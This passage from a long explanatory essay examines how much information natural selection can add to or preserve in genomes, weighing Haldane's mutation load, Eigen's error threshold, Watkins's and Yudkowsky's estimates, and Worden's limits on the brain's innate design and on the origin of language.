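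Real genes don't interact this strongly. If they did, an offspring with a single new mutation would be no more likely to resemble its parents in fitness than an unrelated organism. A real organism also couldn't survive with a random genome. The NK result is useful as an extreme case, since real genomes lie somewhere between 24 and 10 million bits.

The divergence that Hledík and colleagues use also has a weakness. Peck and Waxman object that if evolution always leads from a given starting genome to the same local optimum, the divergence can assign that genome millions of bits. This is true after enough time, because mutation and drift would eventually scramble the starting genome without selection, while selection keeps the population where it is. The divergence therefore counts the letters that selection preserved as well as those it introduced.

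But if each run starts from a different random genome, the runs with selection end up scattered among an enormous number of local optima, and the divergence is at most a few hundred bits. This comparison is better for measuring how much design selection has added, because it doesn't attribute the starting genome to selection.

### Does the random part matter?

A speed limit bounds the information that selection contributes, which can be much less than the information needed to describe the resulting genome exactly. In the extreme NK case, describing the final genome takes 10 million bits, but selection contributed only about 24. Copying that genome would still take all 10 million, because any mistake would make it worse.

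Almost none of them are needed to get an equally fit genome. Testing about 15 million random genomes would turn up one, and its letters would have almost nothing in common with the first genome's. In this sense the random part doesn't matter, just as the digits of a telephone number could have been different when the company assigned them, even though we have to dial them correctly.

The same reasoning applies to the divergence. If selection reliably produces a brain of at least a certain quality using D bits of selected information, mutation and drift alone must produce one as good with probability at least 1/2^D. For 24 bits, this minimum is about one in 17 million. For 100 million bits, it is so small that a blind search with that chance of success would never succeed in practice.

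The telephone number is a poor analogy when random parts have to match. If a lock and its key were both cut at random, they would almost never fit, even though any shape would do for either one alone. Selection would have to produce the match, which would then count towards the selected information. Constructive neutral evolution doesn't need selection for this because the parts already work together before the organism comes to depend on them. For other structures, such as a nerve fibre that has to find a particular target, we can't assume that the fit arose without selection.

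The word "reliably" also matters because selected information is an average over many runs of evolution, most of which might never produce a brain of the quality in question. If only one run in a thousand produces one, an average of 10 bits per run is mathematically compatible with a brain that mutation and drift alone would produce only once in 2^10,000 runs. We can therefore infer much less about the human brain from a limit on the average if that brain evolved by rare luck.

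## How much information can selection keep against mutation?

*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) puts the human mutation rate at 1.2 copying errors per 100 million letters per generation. A parent who passes on three billion letters therefore passes on about 36 new errors. Most are harmless, but some damage letters that selection had fixed. If selection didn't remove the damaged versions as fast as they arose, the selected information would gradually disappear. The maximum amount of information selection can maintain therefore depends on how much damage it can remove in one generation.

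### One mutation, one death

Mutation load is the part of the genetic load caused by recurring harmful mutations. Haldane calculated it in 1937, twenty years before his work on the cost of replacing variants.

Suppose organisms have one copy of the genome, a harmful version of some site arises with probability μ in each newborn, and carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring. Selection then removes a fraction s of the harmful copies in each generation. If q is their frequency, removal balances mutation when sq = μ, so q settles at μ/s. The average loss of fitness is the frequency of carriers times the harm to each:

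(μ/s) × s = μ.

The severity s has cancelled out. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears at once. One that kills only one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 organisms before one of them dies of it, as Yudkowsky explains in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Either way, each new mutation eventually causes one death or one failure to reproduce. According to a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, this means that if glasses make short sight less dangerous, it will become more common until it does as much harm as before.

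The rule has exceptions even for a single site. If a mutation harms only organisms with two copies of it, each death removes both copies, so the load is half as large.

With many sites, the losses multiply. If each newborn has U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fixed fraction regardless of the others, the population's average fitness is e^(−U) times that of an organism with no harmful mutations. If such an organism always survived, each pair would need 2e^U offspring to keep the population stable. That is about 4 offspring if U is 0.69, 15 if U is 2, and 44,000 if U is 10.

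### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a similar limit in 1971 for the molecules that may have preceded living cells. Suppose only one sequence of G letters replicates well, and each letter has a probability μ of changing when the molecule is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−Gμ). If selection discards half of the copies, at least half must be perfect to keep the sequence intact, so the longest sequence that selection can maintain has

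G = ln 2/μ

letters. At one error per hundred letters, that is 69. In a longer sequence, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the information is lost in what Eigen called an error catastrophe.

This limit makes the origin of life hard to explain. Accurate copying needs enzymes, but the genes for those enzymes would be much longer than 69 letters, so they couldn't have survived before accurate copying existed. Peck and Waxman's 2010 paper *Is Life Impossible?* took up this problem. Hledík and colleagues cite it, along with work by Watkins, as showing that a population can maintain more information than Eigen's limit allows, notably if it recombines.

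Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, argues that the sudden catastrophe comes from assuming that only one sequence works. If each wrong letter instead lowers fitness by a fixed fraction, information declines gradually as the mutation rate rises, and there is no maximum length. For example, a genome might have 10,000 two-state sites and a mutation rate of 0.01 per site, with each wrong state lowering fitness by 10%. By Altenberg's formula, about 91% of the sites are in the right state at equilibrium, and the genome holds about 5,600 bits, even though each copy has 100 new errors and Eigen's limit would allow only 69 sites.

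However, Altenberg's calculation assumes an infinite population. The average organism in this example is about 10⁻⁴⁰ times as fit as a perfect one, and no finite population would contain anything close to perfect. Watkins showed that a finite population of N organisms without recombination can keep only on the order of (ln N)/μ bits, even if only the best organism breeds. For a million organisms at this mutation rate, that is on the order of 1,400 bits. Altenberg is right that the threshold needn't be sharp, but without recombination the limit is still roughly 1/μ.

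### Williams's ceiling and the 25 megabytes

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams argued that most lineages reached their information ceiling long ago. After that, selection could add new information only about as fast as old information was lost. According to LessWrong, he saw no reason to think that mammals are more complex than dinosaurs were. Yudkowsky adopted this view and guessed that multicellular organisms reached the ceiling within their first hundred million generations. In *Genetic recombination as DNA repair* (2016), Parkhomchuk, McHardy and Shadrin similarly propose that every species keeps the maximum complexity that its way of life requires and that mutation and selection allow.

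Williams didn't give the ceiling in bits, so Yudkowsky tried to calculate it and arrived at the 25 megabytes described earlier. Many mammals have more than four offspring, but many deaths are due to luck, so he estimated that mammals get about one bit of selection per generation. At his mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per letter, a genome with 10⁸ meaningful letters has one harmful error per copy, and he reasoned that one bit of selection could remove errors at that rate.

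The weakest step is equating one bit of selection with the removal of one error per genome copy. Mammals have two copies, so a newborn would have two new harmful mutations. By the formula above, each pair would then need 15 offspring. With four offspring, the same formula implies that selection could protect only about 35 million letters, or 9 megabytes. So even if the rule of one death per mutation were correct, 25 megabytes would be a rough figure.

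Yudkowsky wrote a program to check the calculation, in which organisms mated at random, each pair had four offspring and the better half of the population survived. The results didn't match the calculation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate in his simulations quadrupled the amount, instead of doubling it as Yudkowsky's reasoning implied. Yudkowsky noted that if this held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

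He advised readers to cite Williams and the Human Genome Project instead of his own figure, but he still believed in a limit, writing that ["only the math I tried to calculate myself should be regarded as having failed"](#). His reasons were that humans have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes, species don't appear to gain thousands of bits per generation, and dogs don't seem more complex than dinosaurs.

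None of these is strong evidence for a maintenance ceiling. The number of genes is a poor measure of how much information controls when and where they are active. The slow gain is evidence about the speed of evolution, and a species could gain information slowly while far below its ceiling. We should expect the same comparison with dinosaurs whether both lineages had reached a ceiling or greater complexity had stopped being useful. Still, as noted on LessWrong, the calculation's failure doesn't show that the genome contains more than 25 megabytes.

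### Why the simulations disagreed

The mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. In the simulations, as in MacKay's model, organisms competed on overall quality, so one death could remove many mutations. The number depends on how much the organisms differ.

Suppose organisms have a single copy of a genome with three billion letters, every letter matters, and the mutation rate is 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation. Each newborn then gains an average of 30 harmful mutations, give or take five or six. If the population starts out perfect, culling the worse half of the first generation lowers the average by only about four, so mutations accumulate.

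As harmful mutations accumulate, organisms vary more in how many they carry. When organisms have 1,400 on average, recombination produces newborns whose mutation counts have a standard deviation of about √1,400, or 37. The half with the fewest mutations average about 0.8 × 37 = 30 fewer than newborns as a whole. At that point, selection removes mutations as fast as they arise, so the average stops rising. Only about one letter in two million is then wrong.

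An asexual population would do much worse. Only one newborn in ten trillion would have no new mutations, so the population couldn't preserve its best genome, and it couldn't use recombination to rebuild that genome from the remaining ones.

The same balance explains the inverse square. Let G be the number of sites and x the fraction that are in the harmful state. Mutation adds μG(1 − x) harmful states per genome, and selection removes about 0.8√(Gx(1 − x)). Setting these equal gives

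number of good sites = G/(1 + Gμ²/0.64).

In a short genome, nearly all sites are good. As the genome gets longer, the number of good sites approaches 0.64/μ², where μ is the mutation rate. For a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 6.4 × 10¹⁵, about two million times the length of the human genome.

Luck doesn't change the conclusion much. If genes account for only 10% of the variation in whatever determines survival, the average organism has about 14,000 harmful mutations instead of 1,400, but this is still only one letter in 200,000.

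Hard selection makes a much bigger difference. Under hard selection, each mutation lowers an organism's chance of survival by a fixed fraction, however good its competitors are. Average fitness then falls to e^(−30) times that of a mutation-free organism, with or without recombination, and the population dies out. The simulations avoided this because they always kept the best half, so each organism only had to be better than its competitors.

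Parkhomchuk and colleagues also found in simulations that recombination increases the complexity a population can maintain. Random mating alone increased it significantly, and choosing mates by quality increased it further.

### Long genomes with little information per site

Watkins derived an inverse-square limit on selected information itself, whereas Yudkowsky's program counted good sites. In Watkins's model, selection keeps the better half of the genomes, and recombination then mixes them so thoroughly that each site in an offspring may come from a different parent. Mutations flip sites in both directions, so a site not under selection is right half the time.

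If the genome is short enough for selection to keep every site right, Watkins gets Eigen's limit of ln 2/μ bits. But a recombining population can keep far more if the genome is so long that each site is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The limit is then about

0.115/μ² bits.

For a mutation rate of 0.001, the short genome holds at most 693 bits and the long one about 115,000. A large population with million-site genomes would hold about 100,000 bits, most of the long genome's limit, even though each site would be right only 69% of the time. Watkins also simulated populations of 500 with ordinary two-parent reproduction and found a large difference between sexual and asexual populations at low mutation rates.

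Watkins compared these long genomes to error-correcting codes, which protect a message by spreading it over more symbols than it needs. He accepted that Eigen's limit applies to the parts of a cell's basic machinery that must be specified exactly. The development of a complex body might instead depend on the combined influence of very many sites, so that no single one matters much. But he didn't know whether evolution would produce such codes, or whether they would be stable if it did.

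His larger limit also doesn't apply directly to humans. At the human mutation rate, it would require an effective population of more than about 20 million and a genome of hundreds of trillions of letters. Hledík and colleagues therefore extended the analysis to smaller populations, and asked how many bits selection can maintain for each unit of C, their measure of the cost of selection. (Culling the worse half of a population costs one unit.)

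Suppose first that selection is so strong that it removes every mutation as soon as it appears. A site with two possible states then holds one bit. In a population of N organisms, Nμ mutations appear at the site in each generation, and removing each one costs 1/(N ln 2). The total cost is μ/ln 2, so selection maintains

ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost.

If selection is weak, with an advantage s well below 1/N, the site holds only about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. But most of the time every organism has the same version, so there is no variation for selection to act on and no cost. The average cost is only about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing one by the other gives N/μ, and a correction for higher mutation rates changes this to

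N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of cost.

With a mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and a population of 10,000, strong selection maintains about 6 × 10⁷ bits per unit of cost, and weak selection maintains about 8 × 10¹¹, more than 10,000 times as many.

Selection of intermediate strength gives an intermediate ratio. In the earlier example with three billion meaningful letters, one extra mutation lowers an organism's fitness by about 2%. This is strong enough to keep nearly every letter right but much weaker than immediate removal. The ratio is then approximately 2 ln 2/(sμ), or about 7 × 10⁹ bits per unit of cost, so culling half the population can protect the whole genome.

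The figure for weak selection is over 100 times the storage capacity of the human genome, so in this idealised case the genome's size would limit the information it holds long before selection did. Maintaining the 270 million bits estimated earlier for three billion weakly selected sites would require less than a thousandth of a bit of selection per generation, which corresponds to a standard deviation in fitness of about 2%.

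In 1995, the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov asked why the accumulation of very slightly harmful mutations, which selection is too weak to remove, hasn't driven species to extinction. Hledík and colleagues answer that selection can still make the better letter slightly more common at each site. Across many sites, these small shifts can move a trait very far from where mutation and drift would leave it.

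### What the large figure assumes

The weak-selection figure assumes free recombination, effects that add up across sites, and only a small fraction of a bit at each site. It therefore applies poorly to a protein that needs a particular amino acid at a particular position, and better to traits such as body size.

Hledík and colleagues tested how much recombination matters by simulating 40 organisms with 10,000 sites each. With free recombination and weak selection, the population kept about as much information as if the sites had evolved separately. Once the strength of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation, chance associations between sites began to interfere with selection, and the population kept less than that. It kept less information under very strong selection than under moderate selection, because very strong selection removed useful variation at other sites. Without recombination,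 the population kept less information at every strength of selection.

Real chromosomes fall between these cases, since neighbouring sites usually stay together for many generations. Gene interactions may also make maintenance harder, and some parts of the genome must be under strong selection. Hledík and colleagues proved a general upper limit on the rate of gain, but nobody has proved one for maintenance. They say such a limit seems out of reach for now. Their calculations show that mutation doesn't impose a universal ceiling near 10⁸ bits, but they don't establish how much information any real genome contains.

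### How much of the human genome is under selection?

Biologists can estimate how much DNA selection currently protects by comparing related species. Purifying selection removes harmful mutations, so the species differ less at sites where most changes are harmful than at sites where changes don't matter and mutations accumulate freely.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues report that such studies estimate that 3–15% of the human genome is under purifying selection, and that methods that allow for rapidly evolving sequences tend to give the higher figures. Peck and Waxman consider a figure of at least 7% well established. In 2023 the Zoonomia Consortium compared the genomes of 240 mammal species and estimated that at least 10.7% of the human genome is unusually conserved.

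| Share under purifying selection | Letters | Size at two bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92 million | 23 megabytes |
| 7% | 210 million | about 50 megabytes |
| 10.7% | 330 million | 83 megabytes |
| 15% | 460 million | 115 megabytes |

Only the lowest estimate fits within Yudkowsky's limit of 10⁸ letters. The others are two to five times that limit, which is further evidence against his calculation, though his result was close for such a rough method.

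The sizes in the table don't measure selected information. Peck and Waxman call their 49-megabyte figure naive, because letters that arose at random can later become indispensable. Many conserved sites also tolerate more than one letter. But Hledík and colleagues point out that DNA with no detectable selection could still hold considerable information in total, with a little at each site.

In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of biochemical activity in human DNA, reached a very different figure, assigning a function to 80% of the genome. But DNA can be biochemically active without being useful to the organism. Half to two thirds of the human genome consists of inactivated transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues agree with many of the criticisms of ENCODE's figure.

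### Limits based on mutation load

Some of ENCODE's critics argued that mutation load alone rules out such a high figure. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) starts from 70 to 150 new mutations per person. If humans could tolerate only one new harmful mutation each per generation, at most about 1% of the genome could depend on its exact sequence. But statistical estimates suggest that each person has 2.1 to 10 new harmful mutations, which raises the maximum to about 10%.

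Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculated how many children people would need in order to offset harmful mutations. He concluded that no more than 25% of the genome can be functional. The University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* gives 10–15% as the likely range.

The calculation is very sensitive to the rate of harmful mutations. Graur assumed that people can have at most 1.8 children each on average, or 3.6 per couple. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assumed that 40% of mutations at functional sites are harmful. With their mutation rate, Graur's method would limit the functional share of the genome to about 2%, which is lower than any of the estimates from comparing species. If 7% were functional, each child would have about two new harmful mutations, and by the same method each couple would need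 about 19 children.

The method fails because it compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. If 5% of the genome is functional and one copy of a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.5%, people have about 320 such mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 18. The chance of having none is about one in 10¹³⁹. In a population of a billion, the person with the fewest has around 230 and is only 1.56 times as fit as the average.

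Galeota-Sprung and colleagues made this comparison for other functional shares. The table gives fitness relative to the average person.

| Functional share | Person with no harmful mutations | Fittest of a billion, if each mutation costs 0.5% | Fittest of a billion, if each costs 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 8 × 10¹³ | 7.39 | 1.88 |

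Even if the whole genome were functional, the fittest person would need only about twice the average number of children with mild mutations, and about seven times the average with more harmful ones. The severity of mutations matters a lot here, although it cancels out of Haldane's formula. Mild mutations spread to more people but affect each carrier's fitness less.

This reply assumes that sites vary independently and that the population stays the same size on average, so fitness depends on how people compare with one another. If mutations lowered everyone's absolute chance of survival, the old load calculation would apply again. The answer, like the speed limit, depends on how much of selection in nature is competition.

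Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on how much of the genome is functional. They think the share may well be low, but conclude that mutation load is unlikely to be the reason. Recent comparisons suggest a share of 7–11%, which may be the amount of DNA whose exact sequence is useful enough for selection to preserve, rather than the most that selection could protect.

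## How many selected bits could the brain have received?

Worden gets his limit of 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) for the brain by assuming that selection gave the nervous system a tenth of a bit in each of 100 million generations. As evidence that brains are this old, he points to trilobites, which had eyes with thousands of receptors 540 million years ago. Such eyes are useless to an animal without a brain that can process their signals.

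But if trilobites already had such brains, the count starts too late, and the 10 million bits leave out whatever design those brains contained. Kimura was more careful, and described his 10⁸ bits as the improvement of higher animals over their ancestors of 500 million years ago. Worden's figure is also a limit on what selection has added since then, although he presents it as a limit on the design of any animal brain. If the ancestors of trilobites had spent 100 million years evolving nervous systems, with one generation a year, that would add 100 million generations and double the limit.

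### The last two million years

The human brain has been growing rapidly for about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that animals have had brains. Worden therefore concludes that humans have added at most a few percent to the brain design they share with other primates. In *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, he gives the fraction as 2/500, or 0.4%, and estimates that the brain has gained only a few kilobytes of new design since language began.

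He mistakenly equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) equates the same period with 100,000 generations of 20 years. With 25-year generations, there would be 80,000. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain could have gained 8,000 to 10,000 bits, or about a kilobyte, instead of 1,000 bits.

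This mistake doesn't affect his percentages, because he calculated them from years. Counting generations makes the human fraction even smaller, since 100,000 is 0.1% of 100 million. The brain must have received much more than a tenth of a bit per generation to reach "a few percent". If it received one bit per generation, it gained 100,000 bits, which is 1% of Worden's 10 million.

The number of bits also depends on the starting date. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. That allows about 300,000 generations of 20 years, three times as many as in Worden's 2 million years. At least one relevant change happened early in this period. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates *ARHGAP11B*, a human-only gene that helped expand the cortex (the brain's folded outer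 layer), to about 5 million years ago.

The table shows how many bits the brain could have gained in the last 100,000 generations, for different rates and different shares.

| Bits per generation, whole body | 1% goes to the brain | 10% goes to the brain | 100% goes to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

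The largest figure is 100,000 times the smallest. With 25-year generations, every figure falls by a fifth. The rate in the bottom row is hard to sustain because it is about three times the maximum rate at which humans can fix new mutations, given linkage. A population could probably sustain it only until its existing variation ran out.

### What counts as the brain's share?

Worden's illustrative tenth is hard to replace with a measurement. Gene counts don't measure how many selected bits went to the brain, and they give very different shares depending on which genes are included. The Human Protein Atlas, a survey of gene activity in human tissues, detects roughly 80% of protein-coding genes in the brain, but only about 13% are clearly more active there than in most other tissues.

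The deeper problem is that one gene can affect several organs. Suppose a variant makes both nerve cells and immune cells grow faster. It would have an even chance of spreading to the whole population without selection, but selection guarantees that it does. Selection has then added one bit to the genome. It has also added one bit to the brain, because brains would otherwise have had only an even chance of getting the trait, and one bit to the immune system for the same reason. Adding up the organs gives two bits, although selection supplied only one.

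As this example shows, the organs' shares of the total gain can add up to more than 100%, so a large share for the immune system does not necessarily leave less for the brain. Worden's claim that the gain must be partitioned among the brain, the immune system and other parts of the body therefore does not always hold. A limit that holds whatever the genes do must assume that the brain could receive every bit. At one bit per generation, Worden's limit then becomes 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

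The number of genetic changes we attribute to a body part can depend heavily on which DNA we include. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* counts single-letter changes that are fixed in humans and lie in regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active. About 2.46 million of these changes are in DNA accessible to the cell's machinery in the developing skeleton of the hand and foot, but only about 292,000 are in DNA specific to that skeleton. Including DNA that other tissues also use therefore makes the count about eight times larger. Neither count measures design, because most of the changes probably have little or no effect. Anyone counting changes for the brain would also have to choose whether to include shared DNA.

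The count also depends on whether we classify a variant by what it does or by why it spread. If the variant above spread only because it protected people from infection, its effect on nerve cells was a by-product. We would then leave it out of an estimate of how much selection for better brains achieved, but include it in an estimate of how much selected information the brain contains, because selection changed the brain whatever the reason. The argument about innate design depends on the second estimate.

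The share can also change over time, and Worden's own theory of language gives a reason to think it rose in humans. In his account, people came to choose mates partly for their intelligence, which they displayed through conversation, and this drove much of the brain's growth over roughly the last million years. If he is right, a tenth is probably too low for the period in which he wants to limit the human addition.

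### Genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees

Comparing genomes gives a partial check on these figures. The chimpanzee consortium found about 35 million single-letter differences between one human genome and one chimpanzee genome, along with 5 million insertions and deletions. Between 14% and 22% of the single-letter differences are at sites that still vary within one of the species, which leaves about 30 million fixed differences at most. If half of these arose on the human side, humans fixed about 15 million changes. At two bits each, those changes could store 30 million bits, or 3.75 megabytes.

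The amount of selected information must be far smaller than this, because most of the differences are due to drift. The insertions and deletions involve more letters but are even harder to interpret. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with the genomes of other apes. Much of this DNA is repetitive, and a single copying accident can add a hundred thousand letters.

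Proteins are easier to study, because researchers can compare changes that alter an amino acid with changes that don't. The consortium counted 38,773 differences that alter amino acids in 13,454 genes. Earlier work on a few genes had suggested that selection fixed about 35% of such changes. When the consortium repeated the analysis with more genes, it found no excess due to selection, though it thought some of the changes must have been adaptive.

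Later estimates fall in between, like the 10–20% from Boyko and colleagues. Soni and Eyre-Walker (2022) estimate 16% in *Factors That Affect the Rates of Adaptive and Nonadaptive Evolution*. *Natural Selection and Genetic Diversity in the Butterfly Heliconius melpomene* cites 13% for humans and 57% for fruit flies, both from a different method. If we apply 16% to the consortium's count, selection fixed about 3,100 changes on the human side. At two bits each, that is about 6,200 bits for the whole body since the split.

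Many of these bits have little to do with thinking. Soni and Eyre-Walker cite a finding that about 30% of adaptive changes in humans and chimpanzees are in proteins that interact with viruses, though these proteins make up only 13% of all protein by length. According to the consortium, the fastest-changing groups of genes are mainly involved in immunity, reproduction and smell, while genes active in the brain change more slowly than average.

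The brain's proteins may even have evolved more slowly as the brain grew. UChicago Medicine's *Complexity constrains evolution of human brain genes* (2006) describes a study that found slower evolution in thousands of genes active in the brain after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. The researchers suspected that these genes interact with so many others that most changes to them do harm. They concluded that changes in protein sequences did not drive the rapid advance of the human brain.

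### Fast-changing DNA and copied genes

If proteins changed so little, regulatory DNA probably contributed more. The best-known candidates are human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution but changed quickly in humans. *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (Gadye, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, on nerve cells grown in dishes. Chimpanzee cells grew only one or two neurites, the thin extensions that connect nerve cells, while human cells grew several. Chimpanzee cells given human accelerated regions grew extra neurites.

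This is good evidence that such regions affect nerve cells, but we can't use it to work out how many bits they gained. Researchers have catalogued about 3,000 of them. If we assume, generously, that selection fixed ten letters in each one, the total is 60,000 bits. Some of the regions probably changed quickly for reasons other than selection, such as a bias in DNA repair that favours certain letters.

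The catalogue is still changing. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* aligns 20 complete sets of ape chromosomes, eight of them human, to find these regions more accurately. Including several people helps separate changes fixed in humans from variants that only some people carry.

Other changes created new genes by copying old ones. In the *NOTCH2NL* family, partial copies of an older gene delay when the cells that produce cortical neurons stop multiplying and mature. Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, count four copies that only humans have, while *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* counts three new functional genes. The second paper also reports that disabling two of the genes in lab-grown human brain tissue made the cells turn into neurons too early.

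A copied gene may contain thousands of letters, but selection doesn't have to accumulate them again one by one. If the copy first appears in one genome among 20,000 and then reaches fixation, it counts as about 14.3 bits by Kimura's measure, regardless of its length. Four such copies total about 57 bits. They may have had a large effect on the brain because they change the behaviour of cells that already existed. The 57-bit total applies only if selection fixed the copies, and Egyes and Gokhman say that the pressures that fixed the genetic changes behind the larger cortex remain poorly understood.

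Some genes that affect the cortex still vary in copy number. *NPEPPS segmental duplication drives position effect expression of TBC1D3* reports that human chromosomes carry 3 to 39 copies of *TBC1D3*, which seems to have helped expand the frontal cortex. A single copy at the edge of the cluster accounts for 45–96% of the family's activity, so a chromosome with 39 copies doesn't contain thirteen times as much useful design as one with three.

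Changes in proteins, accelerated regions and these copied genes add up to fewer than 70,000 bits, even on the generous assumption about accelerated regions. One bit per generation since the split would allow about 300,000 bits, so the known changes fit within Worden's limit. This is a weak test, because the count omits other regulatory DNA and small shifts in the frequency of genetic variants, which would account for most of any further gain.

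### A small design or a small addition?

Worden concludes that the brain's whole innate design is small and that humans have added only a small part of it. A faster rate affects these two conclusions very differently.

The size of the whole design depends directly on the rate. At 100 bits per generation, a lineage could gain 10 billion bits in 100 million generations, more than the human genome can store. The amount of DNA that selection protects would then limit the design, rather than the number of generations. Recent estimates put that amount at 50 to 83 megabytes for the whole body, which is 40 to 66 times Worden's limit of 1.25 megabytes for the brain. We can't tell how much of it shapes the brain, for the reasons given above, but Worden's limit holds only if selection is about as slow as Worden thinks.

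The human fraction is less sensitive to the rate and the brain's share. If both stay the same throughout, they cancel out, and the last 2 million years account for 0.1% of the gain whether selection adds a tenth of a bit or ten bits per generation. The fraction grows only if the older design reaches some other limit while humans keep gaining. Suppose the brain's design can't exceed a tenth of the 83 megabytes, or about 66 million bits. At 100 bits per generation, with a tenth for the brain, humans would have added a million bits, or 1.5% of the maximum. At 1,000 bits per generation, they would have added 15%.

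However, this calculation divides one upper limit by another, so the result isn't an upper limit on the true fraction. Suppose selection had put only 100,000 bits into the primate brain, far less than Worden's limit allows. If humans gained the full 10,000 bits, the design would have grown by 10%. To conclude that the human addition was at most a few percent, Worden also has to assume that the older design was fairly close to its limit, or that the human addition was far below its own.

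The genetic comparison is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any speed limit. Only about 0.5% of the letters in the human genome have changed since the split. Suppose the primate brain contained 10 million bits and humans added another million in the last 2 million years. At two bits per letter, selection would have had to fix 500,000 letters for their effects on the brain, a tenth of the roughly 5 million letters fixed in that time. But only about a tenth of the genome is under detectable selection, and letters there change less often than elsewhere. Nearly every change in that DNA would therefore have to have improved the brain, which is hard to believe.

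Small shifts at many sites could add some information that this calculation misses. But it seems much safer to claim that humans added few bits to the primate design than to claim that the whole design is tiny.

Worden goes further and says the human brain mainly has more circuits than other primate brains, rather than different ones. A limit on bits can't establish this, because ten thousand bits could specify 5,000 letters of DNA, which might change how nerve cells connect as easily as how many there are.

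### Could language have appeared in one step?

Worden mainly uses the small human addition in an argument about language. The linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues have proposed that human language depends on an operation called merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, "the" and "dog" make "the dog", which can combine with "saw" to make "saw the dog". Because the operation can repeat without limit, a finite vocabulary can produce an unlimited number of sentences. On their account, merge appeared in a single rapid event within the last 200,000 years and built on abilities that already existed.

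Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. The chance that a given person has the right 24 bits by luck is 2⁻²⁴. The breeding population at the time was about 10,000, or roughly 2¹³, so the chance that anyone had them is

2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹.

Worden says we can dismiss any theory that needs an event with a probability below one in a billion, and he rejects the single-event account on this basis. But the probability he gives for that event, 2⁻¹¹, is about one in 2,000, far above his cut-off. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* describes the same number as one in a hundred billion, which would be 10⁻¹¹, so he may have confused powers of two with powers of ten.

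In a population of this size, the innovation would have to require 43 bits for the chance of anyone getting it by luck in a single generation to fall below one in a billion. But 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations of 25 years, and if every newborn were an independent draw, we would expect someone to get the right 24 bits about four times in that period. Newborns inherit nearly all of their design from their parents, so they are not independent draws, and this calculation can't give us the true odds.

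A more realistic calculation considers one particular mutation. A human genome has about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so picking out one of them takes 33 bits. At the human mutation rate, any particular one arises about once every 12,500 generations in a population of 10,000, or about once in 310,000 years. A useful mutation would usually disappear by chance soon after it arose, so the wait for one to spread would be longer, but not absurdly long. Counting bits doesn't answer the important question of whether one mutation, acting on a brain that was nearly ready for language, could produce merge.

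Worden argues that if merge needed fewer than 24 bits, that would be remarkably little new design for something so important to our species. But Chomsky's colleagues themselves call the change relatively minor, and a small genetic change can have a large effect if most of the machinery already exists, as in Worden's own example of a gene that restores the eyes of moles.

He also says that MacKay's much faster rate, if correct, would be consistent with the sudden origin of merge. But it would hardly help explain a sudden origin, for the same reason that a fish couldn't evolve the forty-bit electric organ in one generation, even at that rate.

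The speed limit itself doesn't rule out merge either. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain could gain 800 bits in 200,000 years, more than thirty times the 24 that Worden supposes merge needed. He objects to the brain gaining all 24 at once, but his limit applies only to long-term averages.

Worden's position on language seems to have softened. According to *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, he argued in 1995 that humans have no innate faculty for learning language (a "language acquisition device") because there had been no time to evolve one since the split from our chimpanzee-like ancestors. Tyler called this conclusion highly dubious. By 2022 Worden thought even 10,000 generations were enough for a language faculty to evolve, provided it reused abilities primates already had.

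In the version Worden now prefers, people store words and grammatical patterns as structured bundles of features and understand sentences by matching and combining these bundles. He suggests that primates already used both the bundles and the matching operation to reason about their social lives, so language mainly required more of the same brain tissue. Like the merge account, this version needs little new design. The two accounts differ over whether language arrived gradually or suddenly, and the speed limit is compatible with both.

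## Can a few selected bits specify a complicated brain?

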